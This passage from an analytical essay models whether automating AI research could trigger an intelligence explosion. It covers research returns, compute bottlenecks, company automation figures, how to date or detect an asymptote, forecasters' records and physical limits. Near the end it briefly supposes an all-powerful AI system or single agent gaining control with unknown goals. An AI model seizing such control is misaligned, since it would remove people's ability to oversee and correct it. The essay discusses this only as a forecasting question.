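| Both inputs matter, and better software only adds researchers | 0.80 / 3 = 0.27 |

In the last row, doubling the efficiency of software doubles the number of AI researchers but leaves the computing power for their experiments unchanged. Combined research input therefore rises by only 26%, a factor of the cube root of two, and the feedback is far too weak for an explosion. Historical data can't easily show which row is right, because staff and computing power rose together. Years in which only one of them grew would be much more informative.

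Many past improvements also depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains when trained with a lot of computing power and much smaller ones otherwise. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli cites, retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. Researchers could probably achieve more than that with a fixed stock of computers today, because the stock is already enormous and new ideas could exploit it. Still, we can't safely assume that software would have improved at a similar rate if the number of computers had stopped growing in 2012.

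Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only a model's main training phase and leave out later training and better software for using tools. They also count researchers without regard to ability, although one exceptional researcher may achieve something that no number of mediocre ones could. Counting paper authors can bias estimates in either direction. A narrow definition of a field leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed to its progress, which distorts the estimate if their numbers grew at a different rate.

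The estimates measure efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. Nobody knows whether returns to research are similar for the two.

### Capability and efficiency

The standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model avoids this by dividing research into tasks and distinguishing progress in capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

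The growth law is the idea production function, with research output R in place of research effort. As technology A improves, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ), and the supply of AI labour X grows as A^η. The numbers of human researchers L and computers stay fixed. Because the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, two limits apply to R:

- R can't exceed L + X, the total supply of human and AI labour.
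- R can't exceed L·A^(μ/(1−σ)), the output if AI labour were unlimited and only the human tasks held research back.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and AI labour worth another 9,000. However many tasks the AI systems learn to do, research output can't rise above ten times its level without AI, because the same computers have to cover all of them. The second limit comes from the tasks people still do. It was 100-fold in the earlier example, where σ was ½ and people did a tenth of the tasks, and it is about 370-fold with Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ. Better efficiency raises only the first limit, and better capability raises only the second.

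In the long run, R grows in line with the lower limit. Substituting each limit into the growth law gives a separate return:

r_E = λη/β for efficiency

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) for capability

Both have to be above 1 for an explosion.

These definitions differ from everyday usage. An AI system that writes better code for the same cost counts as more efficient, not more capable, because it could already write code. A system that chose research directions better than any human scientist would also count only as more efficient. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which features prominently in the takeoff forecast that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published with its *AI 2027* scenario.

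### How close efficiency is to the threshold

Tadepalli estimates r_E by dividing the growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by the growth rate of research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four measurements that differ widely. The last column shows what r_E would be if each measurement were used alone.

| Measurement | Gain per year | Weight | r_E on its own |
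|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power for training language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power for training image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The first measurement is closest to the quantity the model uses, but it covers a small set of open models over about a year and a half. The denominator is just as debatable. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading laboratories since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate instead would raise r_E to about 4.4. The numerator and denominator also cover different periods, since most of the efficiency data come from before the hiring boom.

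For capability, Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days. To convert this trend into a share of research work automated, Tadepalli needs to know how much of that work lies in tasks of each length. He estimates from METR's own tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to computing power. These estimates give an r_C of 3.45, which means capability has been improving more than three times as fast as the threshold requires.

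That margin depends on how well a few tasks represent the rest of research. The fit uses 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours, yet the model extends the pattern to projects lasting months. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, which much real research lacks. With the least favourable value in Tadepalli's range for the distribution of task lengths, r_C falls to about 1.4. It falls about as far if σ is zero, meaning that no task can make up for another. With both changes, it falls to about 0.5.

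To allow for such errors, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range.

| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, r_E | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability, r_C | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in the 49% of draws in which both returns are above 1. Efficiency alone is too low in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. The median for capability is well below the central estimate because the ranges for σ and task lengths lie mostly on the unfavourable side of their central values.

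The 49% is the share of draws from rough input ranges that produce an explosion. Different ranges would change it, so Tadepalli is right not to call it the probability of an explosion. The analysis is more useful for identifying where the uncertainty comes from. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. No draw in the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produces an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. The growth of time horizons, probably the best-known measure of AI progress, contributes almost nothing to the uncertainty because capability seldom limits the feedback loop.

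Tadepalli also finds that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. This result is more robust than the 49% figure, because errors in estimating the growth of research staff raise or lower both returns together and don't affect which is lower. But the model includes only the computers that run AI researchers, not the ones they use to test their ideas.

### Computing power for experiments

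A researcher who thinks of a better way to train models usually has to train some to find out whether it works. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more computers for experiments than it has now, most of the researchers might be waiting for results.

Economists often represent such a constraint with a formula like this one, where C is computing power for experiments and L is research labour:

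pace of research = (½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements. If C is fixed at 1 and L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, so the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, that limit is 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* similarly estimates a speed-up of about 30-fold from an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers. A fixed limit rules out a vertical asymptote, but a 30-fold speed-up would still allow a decade of progress in four months. The limit is sensitive to ρ, falling to 2 when ρ is −1 and rising to 1,024 when ρ is −0.1.

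In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. According to Tadepalli, they got opposite answers depending on how they defined the computing input. When they counted all research computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means extra researchers can readily make up for scarce computers. When they counted experiments close in size to the largest training runs, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, so adding one without the other achieves nothing.

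The definitions give such different results because the largest models keep growing. If a company's research computing power and the largest training run both grow tenfold, the company can run no more full-sized experiments than before. The result then depends on whether researchers need experiments of that size. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better methods could let them predict more, but some ideas that work on small models stop working on large ones.

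Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, which Forethought argues would solve the problem. It wouldn't if experiments have to keep up with the frontier, because the same algorithms make the largest training run more effective to the same degree.

Past growth is some evidence against a very strict limit. Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold, so computing power per researcher has nearly doubled every year. If research needed computing power and staff in fixed proportions, most of the extra computing power would have been wasted, and it evidently wasn't. This argument works well if the limit is on total computing power, but is much weaker if the limit is on the number of full-sized experiments, which has grown far more slowly.

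OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company restricted work on its newest models for security reasons, and the computing power devoted to them in one type of training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved enough of it to other models to offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, so computing power was scarce even with the researchers and AI agents that OpenAI already had. This episode doesn't show how much a far larger AI workforce could get out of the same chips.

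### Reports from inside the companies

OpenAI also published measurements of how much its researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing code. Until June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the hours its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and researchers who ran experiments were averaging more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025.

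If a day of agent time were worth a day of a researcher's time, OpenAI's research labour would have roughly quadrupled, and with λ = 1 its progress would be about four times as fast. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these figures, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. It notes that its computing power has also grown significantly. High-level planning accounts for very little of what the agents produce. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Li and colleagues point out that usage figures like these are not estimates of effective research labour or of r.

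Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues report, have risen just as steeply. AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. This second measure is more relevant, since writing code is only part of what researchers do. Both measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add that the most widely used benchmarks may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice.

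Google DeepMind has given two accounts that seem to conflict. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The interview included no estimate of the effect's size, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026).

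Both accounts could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without AI's help, so AI could make a major contribution just by keeping the pace steady. The laboratory's recent models may also have gained more from AI than earlier ones did. But Google has other reasons to be moving faster. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Google's parent company is expected to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. An executive's remark can't show how much of the progress would have happened without the AI or without the money.

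### Why a speed-up does not show that r is above 1

Even a well-measured speed-up would be weak evidence about r by itself. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every year because a company keeps hiring researchers. AI then takes over all the research, which multiplies research labour by four overnight, and the company stops hiring. With λ = 1, progress immediately becomes four times as fast, whatever the value of β. The table shows what happens next for β = 1.25 and β = 0.8.

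| Time since automation | Efficiency with r = 0.8 | Efficiency with r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 times | 2.1 times |
| 6 months | 3.3 times | 5.1 times |
| 1.8 years | 26 times | asymptote |
| 4.3 years | 256 times | no value |

With r = 0.8, progress begins to slow on the first day but takes 4.3 years to fall back to one doubling a year. By then software is 256 times as efficient, compared with about 20 times if the old trend had continued. People living through those years would reasonably call them a period of astonishing acceleration, and for the first three months they would have trouble telling whether an explosion had begun.

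DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, but that doesn't show that r is below 1, because the feedback is weak while people do most of the research. If AI supplies a fifth of effective research labour, a 1% improvement in software adds only about 0.2% to the total, so progress is self-sustaining only if r is above 5. At half the labour, r has to be above 2. A company could therefore see steady progress for years and then cross the threshold as automation neared completion, with no change in r. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

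Growth in time horizons is ambiguous in the same way. By Chan and colleagues' reading of the trend, METR's measure doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continued, AI would handle projects of several months by mid-2028. A feedback loop would make the doubling faster, but so would a surge in spending, and staff and computing power grew rapidly in these years. Tadepalli estimates that software accounts for 46% of horizon growth. On that estimate, if computing power stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, the recent doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285 days. An explosion would have to offset that slowdown before horizons could grow faster than they do now.

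Measuring r requires changing one input while holding the others fixed. Ho and Whitfill think the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise, and argue that experiments are the best way to improve on them. A company could give two similar research teams the same computing power, give one of them ten times as much AI labour, and compare how much each improves a model's efficiency. That would measure λ with computing power held constant. Measuring β would take longer, because the company would have to repeat the comparison on better and better software to see how quickly the gains from the same effort shrink. Much of the necessary data exists only inside companies, and Chan and colleagues would like them to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

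## How well an approaching asymptote can be dated or detected

Even if experiments showed that r is above 1, people would still need to know when the asymptote would come and whether it was already close. Researchers who study volcanoes and landslides face a similar problem, because tremors and ground movements often speed up before an eruption or collapse. Their failure forecast method assumes that the rate X of such a signal follows the growth law dX/dt = c·X^(1+ε). The forecast is the date at which X would become infinite.

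If ε is 1, the inverse 1/X falls in a straight line and reaches zero on that date. Suppose a hillside creeps 1 cm a day at first and 2 cm a day ten days later. The inverse has fallen from 1 to ½, so the line reaches zero on day 20. But Bevilacqua, Pitman and colleagues (2018) report in *Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* that ε usually lies between 0.7 and 1.3 for volcanoes. The same two measurements put the collapse on day 26 if ε is 0.7 and on day 17 if it is 1.3. Forecasters therefore need a good estimate of ε, but the more accurate of the two standard ways to estimate it requires the date of the eruption, so it works only in hindsight.

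Volcanologists can test their methods on past eruptions and landslides, but there are no records of past intelligence explosions to test forecasts against. Bevilacqua and colleagues used records from Mount St Helens in 1981–82 and the 1963 landslide above the Vajont Dam in Italy, among others. Their model also assumes that random disturbances fade, typically losing 63% of their effect within 15 days, so a quiet week barely changes the forecast. Research may not return to an underlying schedule after a disturbance, and a discovery that comes six months late could delay everything that depends on it.

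### A random date

Li and colleagues build such lasting delays into a model of automated AI research. Software efficiency A rises in steps that each multiply it by the same factor. The wait for the next step is random, and the chance that the step comes at any given moment doesn't depend on how long the wait has already lasted. Each step shortens the expected wait for the next one.

If each improvement doubles A and ε is 0.39, each expected wait is 76% as long as the last. Starting from 4.5 months, the waits average 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 months and so on, and the infinite series sums to 19.0 months. That is later than the smooth model's 16.65 months, because a doubling in progress doesn't speed up research until it is complete. The actual date varies widely, with a 5% chance of coming within 9.7 months and a 5% chance of coming after 31.9. Randomness changes only the date, and the asymptote still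 occurs if and only if r is above 1.

The model assumes that improvements arrive independently of one another and without setbacks, that ε stays constant as A grows, and that computing power and data never run short. It also leaves out deployment time, although any fixed delay would remove the asymptote. Li and colleagues chose their numbers as illustrations and offer no forecast of AI development.

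### Uncertainty that shrinks only with the time left

Even someone who knew every parameter of this model exactly would have to keep revising the forecast date of the asymptote. At the start, the forecast is month 19.0. Once the first doubling arrives, an average of 14.5 months remains, so the forecast becomes month 16.5 if that doubling took two months and month 23.5 if it took nine. Between doublings, the forecast moves one day later with each day that passes, because the expected wait for the next doubling stays the same however long one has already waited.

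The time left always averages 4.22 times the current expected wait, and its 90% range always runs from 2.15 to 7.10 times that wait.

| Expected wait for the next doubling | Average time left | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1–7.1 months |
| 1 week | 4.2 weeks | 2.1–7.1 weeks |

The range narrows in calendar time but not relative to the time left, whose standard deviation is always 37% of its average. The wait in progress accounts for 42% of the variance, and when it ends, the next wait accounts for the same share of the remaining variance. More data could improve estimates of λ and β but couldn't reduce this uncertainty. Equal-sized improvements are also the most predictable kind. In one family of models where the sizes vary, the standard deviation rises to 49% of the same average time left.

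This makes it hard to decide when to start preparing. Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare a response and wants a 95% chance of having it ready before the asymptote. There is a 5% chance that the time left is less than 2.148 times the expected wait, so the government has to start while the expected wait is at least 12/2.148 = 5.59 months. In the illustration, the expected wait has already fallen to 4.5 months and the chance of an asymptote within a year is 14%, so the government should have started one doubling earlier, when the expected wait was 5.9 months. It would probably need the response some time before the asymptote, which makes the deadline earlier still. In this model, it therefore makes more sense to tie a plan to the current doubling time than to a calendar date.

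### A wait with no finite average

Nobody knows ε exactly, and small values put the asymptote very far in the future. In the smooth version of the model, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the time to the asymptote from 5.4 years to 54.

Li and colleagues draw r from a distribution matching the 90% interval for computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the asymptote is 17.3 months, but the mean is infinite, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten.

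The average wait can be infinite even when the median is short. For long waits, doubling the length roughly halves the chance of exceeding it. Waits of 10 to 20 years are therefore about half as likely as waits of 5 to 10 years but last twice as long, so both ranges add about the same amount to the average. Each further doubling adds about that amount again, so the sum grows without limit. This holds for any distribution that gives ε a real chance of lying just above zero. Averaging the dates implied by different values of ε is therefore pointless, although the median is still meaningful.

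### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues ask how many improvements an observer would have to see, under very favourable conditions, just to tell whether progress is accelerating. The observer knows the starting rate, knows that growth is either steady or accelerating with ε = 0.39, and sees the exact arrival time of every improvement. The observer decides once, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

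Early doublings provide almost no evidence about whether growth is steady or accelerating. Under steady growth, every doubling takes 4.5 months on average, while under acceleration the second takes 3.4 months on average. But waits vary so much that even under steady growth, 53% of them are shorter than 3.4 months. By the ninth doubling, the average wait under acceleration is only about 16 days, and steady growth would produce a wait that short 11% of the time.

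If ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement, the evidence grows roughly as ℓ²·n³ after n improvements. For small ℓ, the number of improvements needed is about 3.19/ℓ^(2/3). Doublings with ε = 0.39 give ℓ = 0.39 × 0.693 = 0.27, and the formula yields 7.6. This ℓ is too large for the approximation to be accurate, and the exact calculation gives nine. The ninth doubling arrives after 17.3 months on average, 91% of the expected 19.0 months. That leaves an average of 1.7 months, far less than the twelve months the response takes.

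The result depends heavily on the size of each improvement. All the times in the table are in months.

| Each improvement raises A by | Average date of the asymptote | 90% range | Improvements needed | Average time of the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
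| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small steps, the random waits between them largely average out, so observers can date the asymptote closely and detect acceleration early. They can do neither if progress depends on a few breakthroughs. We don't know which row is closest to AI research, because there is no agreed way to decide what counts as one improvement. Li and colleagues give the example of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, in 372 groups of related results. An observer could count 722 new ideas or 372, and would still not know how many of them help AI research.

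Real observers also lack most of the knowledge that the test assumes. If they had to estimate the starting rate too, they would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. In the doubling case, that would leave less than two weeks on average. No fixed number of improvements would be enough to detect arbitrarily slight acceleration. But observers could use evidence that the test leaves out, such as experiments inside companies that measure r directly.

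The test concerns only the shape of the curve. An observer who failed it could still notice that something extraordinary was happening, and could have good reason to act on the speed alone. By the ninth doubling, software has become 512 times as efficient in about a year and a half, whereas steady growth would take more than three years on average.

### Why the doomsday date looked reliable

The population forecast for November 2026 seemed to pass a demanding test of this kind. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date using the formula and the population evidence of their own times. The table takes one year from each reign and compares the claimed accuracy with the time left until the predicted date.

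| Forecaster | Years before the fitted date | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy as a share of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne, 800 | 1,227 | within 300 years | 24% |
| Elizabeth I, 1600 | 427 | within 110 years | 26% |
| Napoleon, 1810 | 217 | within 30 years | 14% |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | 67 | within about 10 years | 15% |

The three researchers measured the errors in these estimates from a date they had fitted themselves, whereas volcanologists measure theirs from an eruption that happened. The estimates' apparent convergence therefore doesn't show that they were approaching a real event. The researchers also chose the hyperbola after seeing the data up to 1958, so Charlemagne's success depends on a formula that someone else selected with 1,150 years of hindsight. The calculation shows at most that early and late data fit the same curve.

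Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that growth would keep following the curve. Take again dA/dt = A²·(1 − A/1000), where A starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000 but no vertical asymptote. An observer who doesn't know about the ceiling assumes that dA/dt = A². Under that law the time left equals the growth time, so the observer estimates the asymptote's date by adding the current growth time to the current date.

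| Level of A | Actual time | Forecast date of the asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.501 | 1.002 |
| 10 | 0.902 | 1.003 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 1.006 |
| 500 | 1.005 | 1.009 |

Although the asymptote never comes, the forecast date moves by less than 1% as A rises from 2 to 500, because the ceiling has hardly any effect until A gets close to it. For population, the link between wealth and births broke, and earlier data could not have revealed when that would happen. The 5.5-year margin on the doomsday date measured only how tightly the data constrained the chosen curve, not the chance that growth would stop following it.

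Even a more flexible fit changed the date. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette fitted a power law to population data up to 1998, and the asymptote moved to about 2078. Adding regular oscillations around the curve moved it to 2052, give or take ten years. They acknowledged that many solutions fitted almost equally well. Population growth had peaked around 1970, so a curve with an asymptote could still fit the total nearly three decades after growth stopped accelerating.

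Tracking total population also made the forecast look successful for far too long. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. By 1987 the growth rate had been falling for almost two decades. Willms found in 2010 that the updated population data no longer supported the model. Anyone watching for an asymptote in AI should therefore check whether the growth rate is still rising as the equation requires, not only whether the level is on the curve.

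### How people have forecast AI progress

Recent AI forecasts show how well people predict a quantity while its growth is accelerating. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

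Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The largest error he found was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, along with a computer-checkable version. Li and colleagues report that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, described the problem as apparently settled.

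Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points every six months would predict 10%.

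These errors are not evidence of an asymptote, because a single jump to a faster exponential would have caused them too. Many of the forecasts covered the same 18 months and missed the same change of trend, so one surprise may account for much of the pattern.

Forecasters who expected fast progress did better on some measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted 88% on a test of software repairs, slightly above the actual 80.9%. They were much less accurate about revenue, expecting leading AI companies to reach an annualised $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

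Forecasts that assumed strong acceleration have mostly overshot. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI research takes off during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Revenue, however, outpaced the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's count.

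Signs of an explosion can appear in one measure and not in another. Scores on METR's tasks have risen so fast that extrapolations have AI soon completing projects lasting years. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* contrasts these extrapolations with OpenAI's records of its own work. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company can't establish a slower long-run trend, but because real research drives the feedback loop, records of it are a better way to detect acceleration than benchmark scores.

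## What can still be forecast beyond the asymptote

Some measures of AI progress could become infinite without making the future any harder to predict. Ord gives the example of mean time between failures, the average time a system works before making a mistake. An AI system that gets 99% of one-hour tasks right works for an average of 100 hours per failure. If its failure rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point each month, the rate reaches zero after ten months, and the mean time between failures becomes infinite.

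| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 200 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 99.99% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The hours per failure follow a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote at month 10. The share of tasks the same system gets right rises steadily and stops at 100%. Judging by the percentages, one would expect the system to keep getting its tasks right in month 11, even though the hours alone might make that month seem impossible to forecast.

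Physicists once had a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one singularity at the centre and another at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the horizon came only from the choice of coordinates, whereas the one at the centre remains in any coordinates. Ord therefore calls an asymptote like the one in the table a coordinate singularity. A new scale removes an asymptote only if the scale has a ceiling, as a percentage does. The logarithm of A has no ceiling, so it becomes infinite on the same date as A.

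METR's time horizons behave somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with a 1% chance of failing in each hour of work has a 50% chance of completing a 69-hour task, so its time horizon is 69 hours. If the chance of failing fell to zero, the horizon would be infinite. METR says its current tasks can't measure horizons beyond 16 hours, but Ord's point would hold however long the tasks were. An infinite horizon would mean only that the system never failed at the kinds of computer work in the benchmark. It might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. It also probably wouldn't drive the feedback loop to an asymptote by itself, because a time horizon measures how long a system can work, not how fast.

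Infinite efficiency would matter more, because in the models of automated research it means unlimited AI labour. But Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current methods succeed at tasks whose results no program can grade. Choosing a better measure can therefore make it possible again to forecast what AI systems will be able to do, but not who will control them or what those people will want.

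### Limits set by physics

Whatever comes after the asymptote will have to obey the laws of physics. Sandberg cites a limit on information that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived. A system with radius R and total energy E can store at most

2πRE/(ħ·c·ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, a fixed number from quantum physics. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre, the limit is about 2.6×10^43 bits.

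Suppose a device of that size stores 10^15 bits today, or about 125 terabytes. Its capacity could double 94 times before reaching the limit. That would take 189 years at one doubling every two years, or 16 years at one every two months. In Yudkowsky's series of shrinking intervals, all 94 doublings would fit into four years. The limit rules out infinite storage on any date, but it allows enormous growth and can't be used to predict when growth will slow.

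The speed of light limits expansion into space. A civilisation that sets out from Earth can reach a volume of at most 4πc³t³/3 after a time t, which is about 4.2 million cubic light years after a century and 4.2 billion after a millennium. This maximum volume grows by about 3% a year after a century, but only 0.3% a year after a millennium. The limit matters most for a fast transition. The nearest star other than the Sun is more than four light years away, so anything that happens in the first year after the asymptote must use the matter and energy of a single star.

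Physics also limits what much greater minds could know. The research group AI Impacts gives the example on its blog of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom. We can therefore forecast that even a superintelligence won't be able to predict the ball's path much beyond the twelfth bounce, although it could presumably build a machine to steer the ball wherever it wanted.

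These forecasts are only as reliable as present-day physics. Vinge suggested in 1998 that some barriers people regard as immutable may be misconceptions. He could be right about any one of them, so the forecasts warrant less than 100% confidence, but they need not be abandoned.

A more serious weakness is that physics sets only an upper bound, and progress could level off many orders of magnitude below it. Ord lists several ceilings that AI could reach much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may also lack information that people never put into words. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, though discussions often assume it would reach them. Different explosions could also stop at different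 levels.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Even if people can't foresee what much greater minds will do, as Vinge argued, they can sometimes foresee the result of someone's actions without foreseeing the actions. Yudkowsky gives an example from chess in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. His best guess would be the strongest move he can find himself, and he would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to beat the lesser grandmaster.

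*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes how, as a program becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves, because they knew it would try to win.

Such a forecast requires knowledge of the stronger player's goals. Yudkowsky also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he expects to arrive, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight and can find the way. If he didn't know where his friend wanted to go, he could infer very little about where they would end up from his friend's skill as a driver. If we thought ten different goals equally likely for an all-powerful AI system, we would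 have ten equally likely futures. Some predictions would hold for most of the ten, because different goals often require the same means, just as we can expect a driver to stop for fuel wherever he is going.

The forecast also requires that no equally capable agent is working against the predicted outcome. If Kasparov plays someone as strong as himself, we can't predict who will win, even though we know both players want to. Rival AI developers could be as evenly matched, and in the hyperbolic models a 1% lead can grow into an overwhelming one. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works best after a single agent has gained control and we know its goals. It doesn't help us predict who gains control or what values they have.

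### Economics, selection and the values of the first superintelligence

Hanson organised a debate, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), on whether anything could be known about what happens after a singularity. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them.

In his own comment, Hanson saw no wall across the future, only the usual fog of possibilities. Vinge had said that people would understand posthumans as little as goldfish understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to think abstractly. People have language and general theories of computation, which should let them understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. Groups of people already manage systems that no individual fully understands.

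The programmer Hal Finney argued in a mailing-list discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, while lice and cockroaches thrive around people. He concluded that people could likewise predict some simple things about posthumans, perhaps by reasoning from natural selection as Hanson did. But insects that coped badly with people may have died out and so don't come to mind as examples. The survivors also had many generations to adapt, whereas people might have only months.

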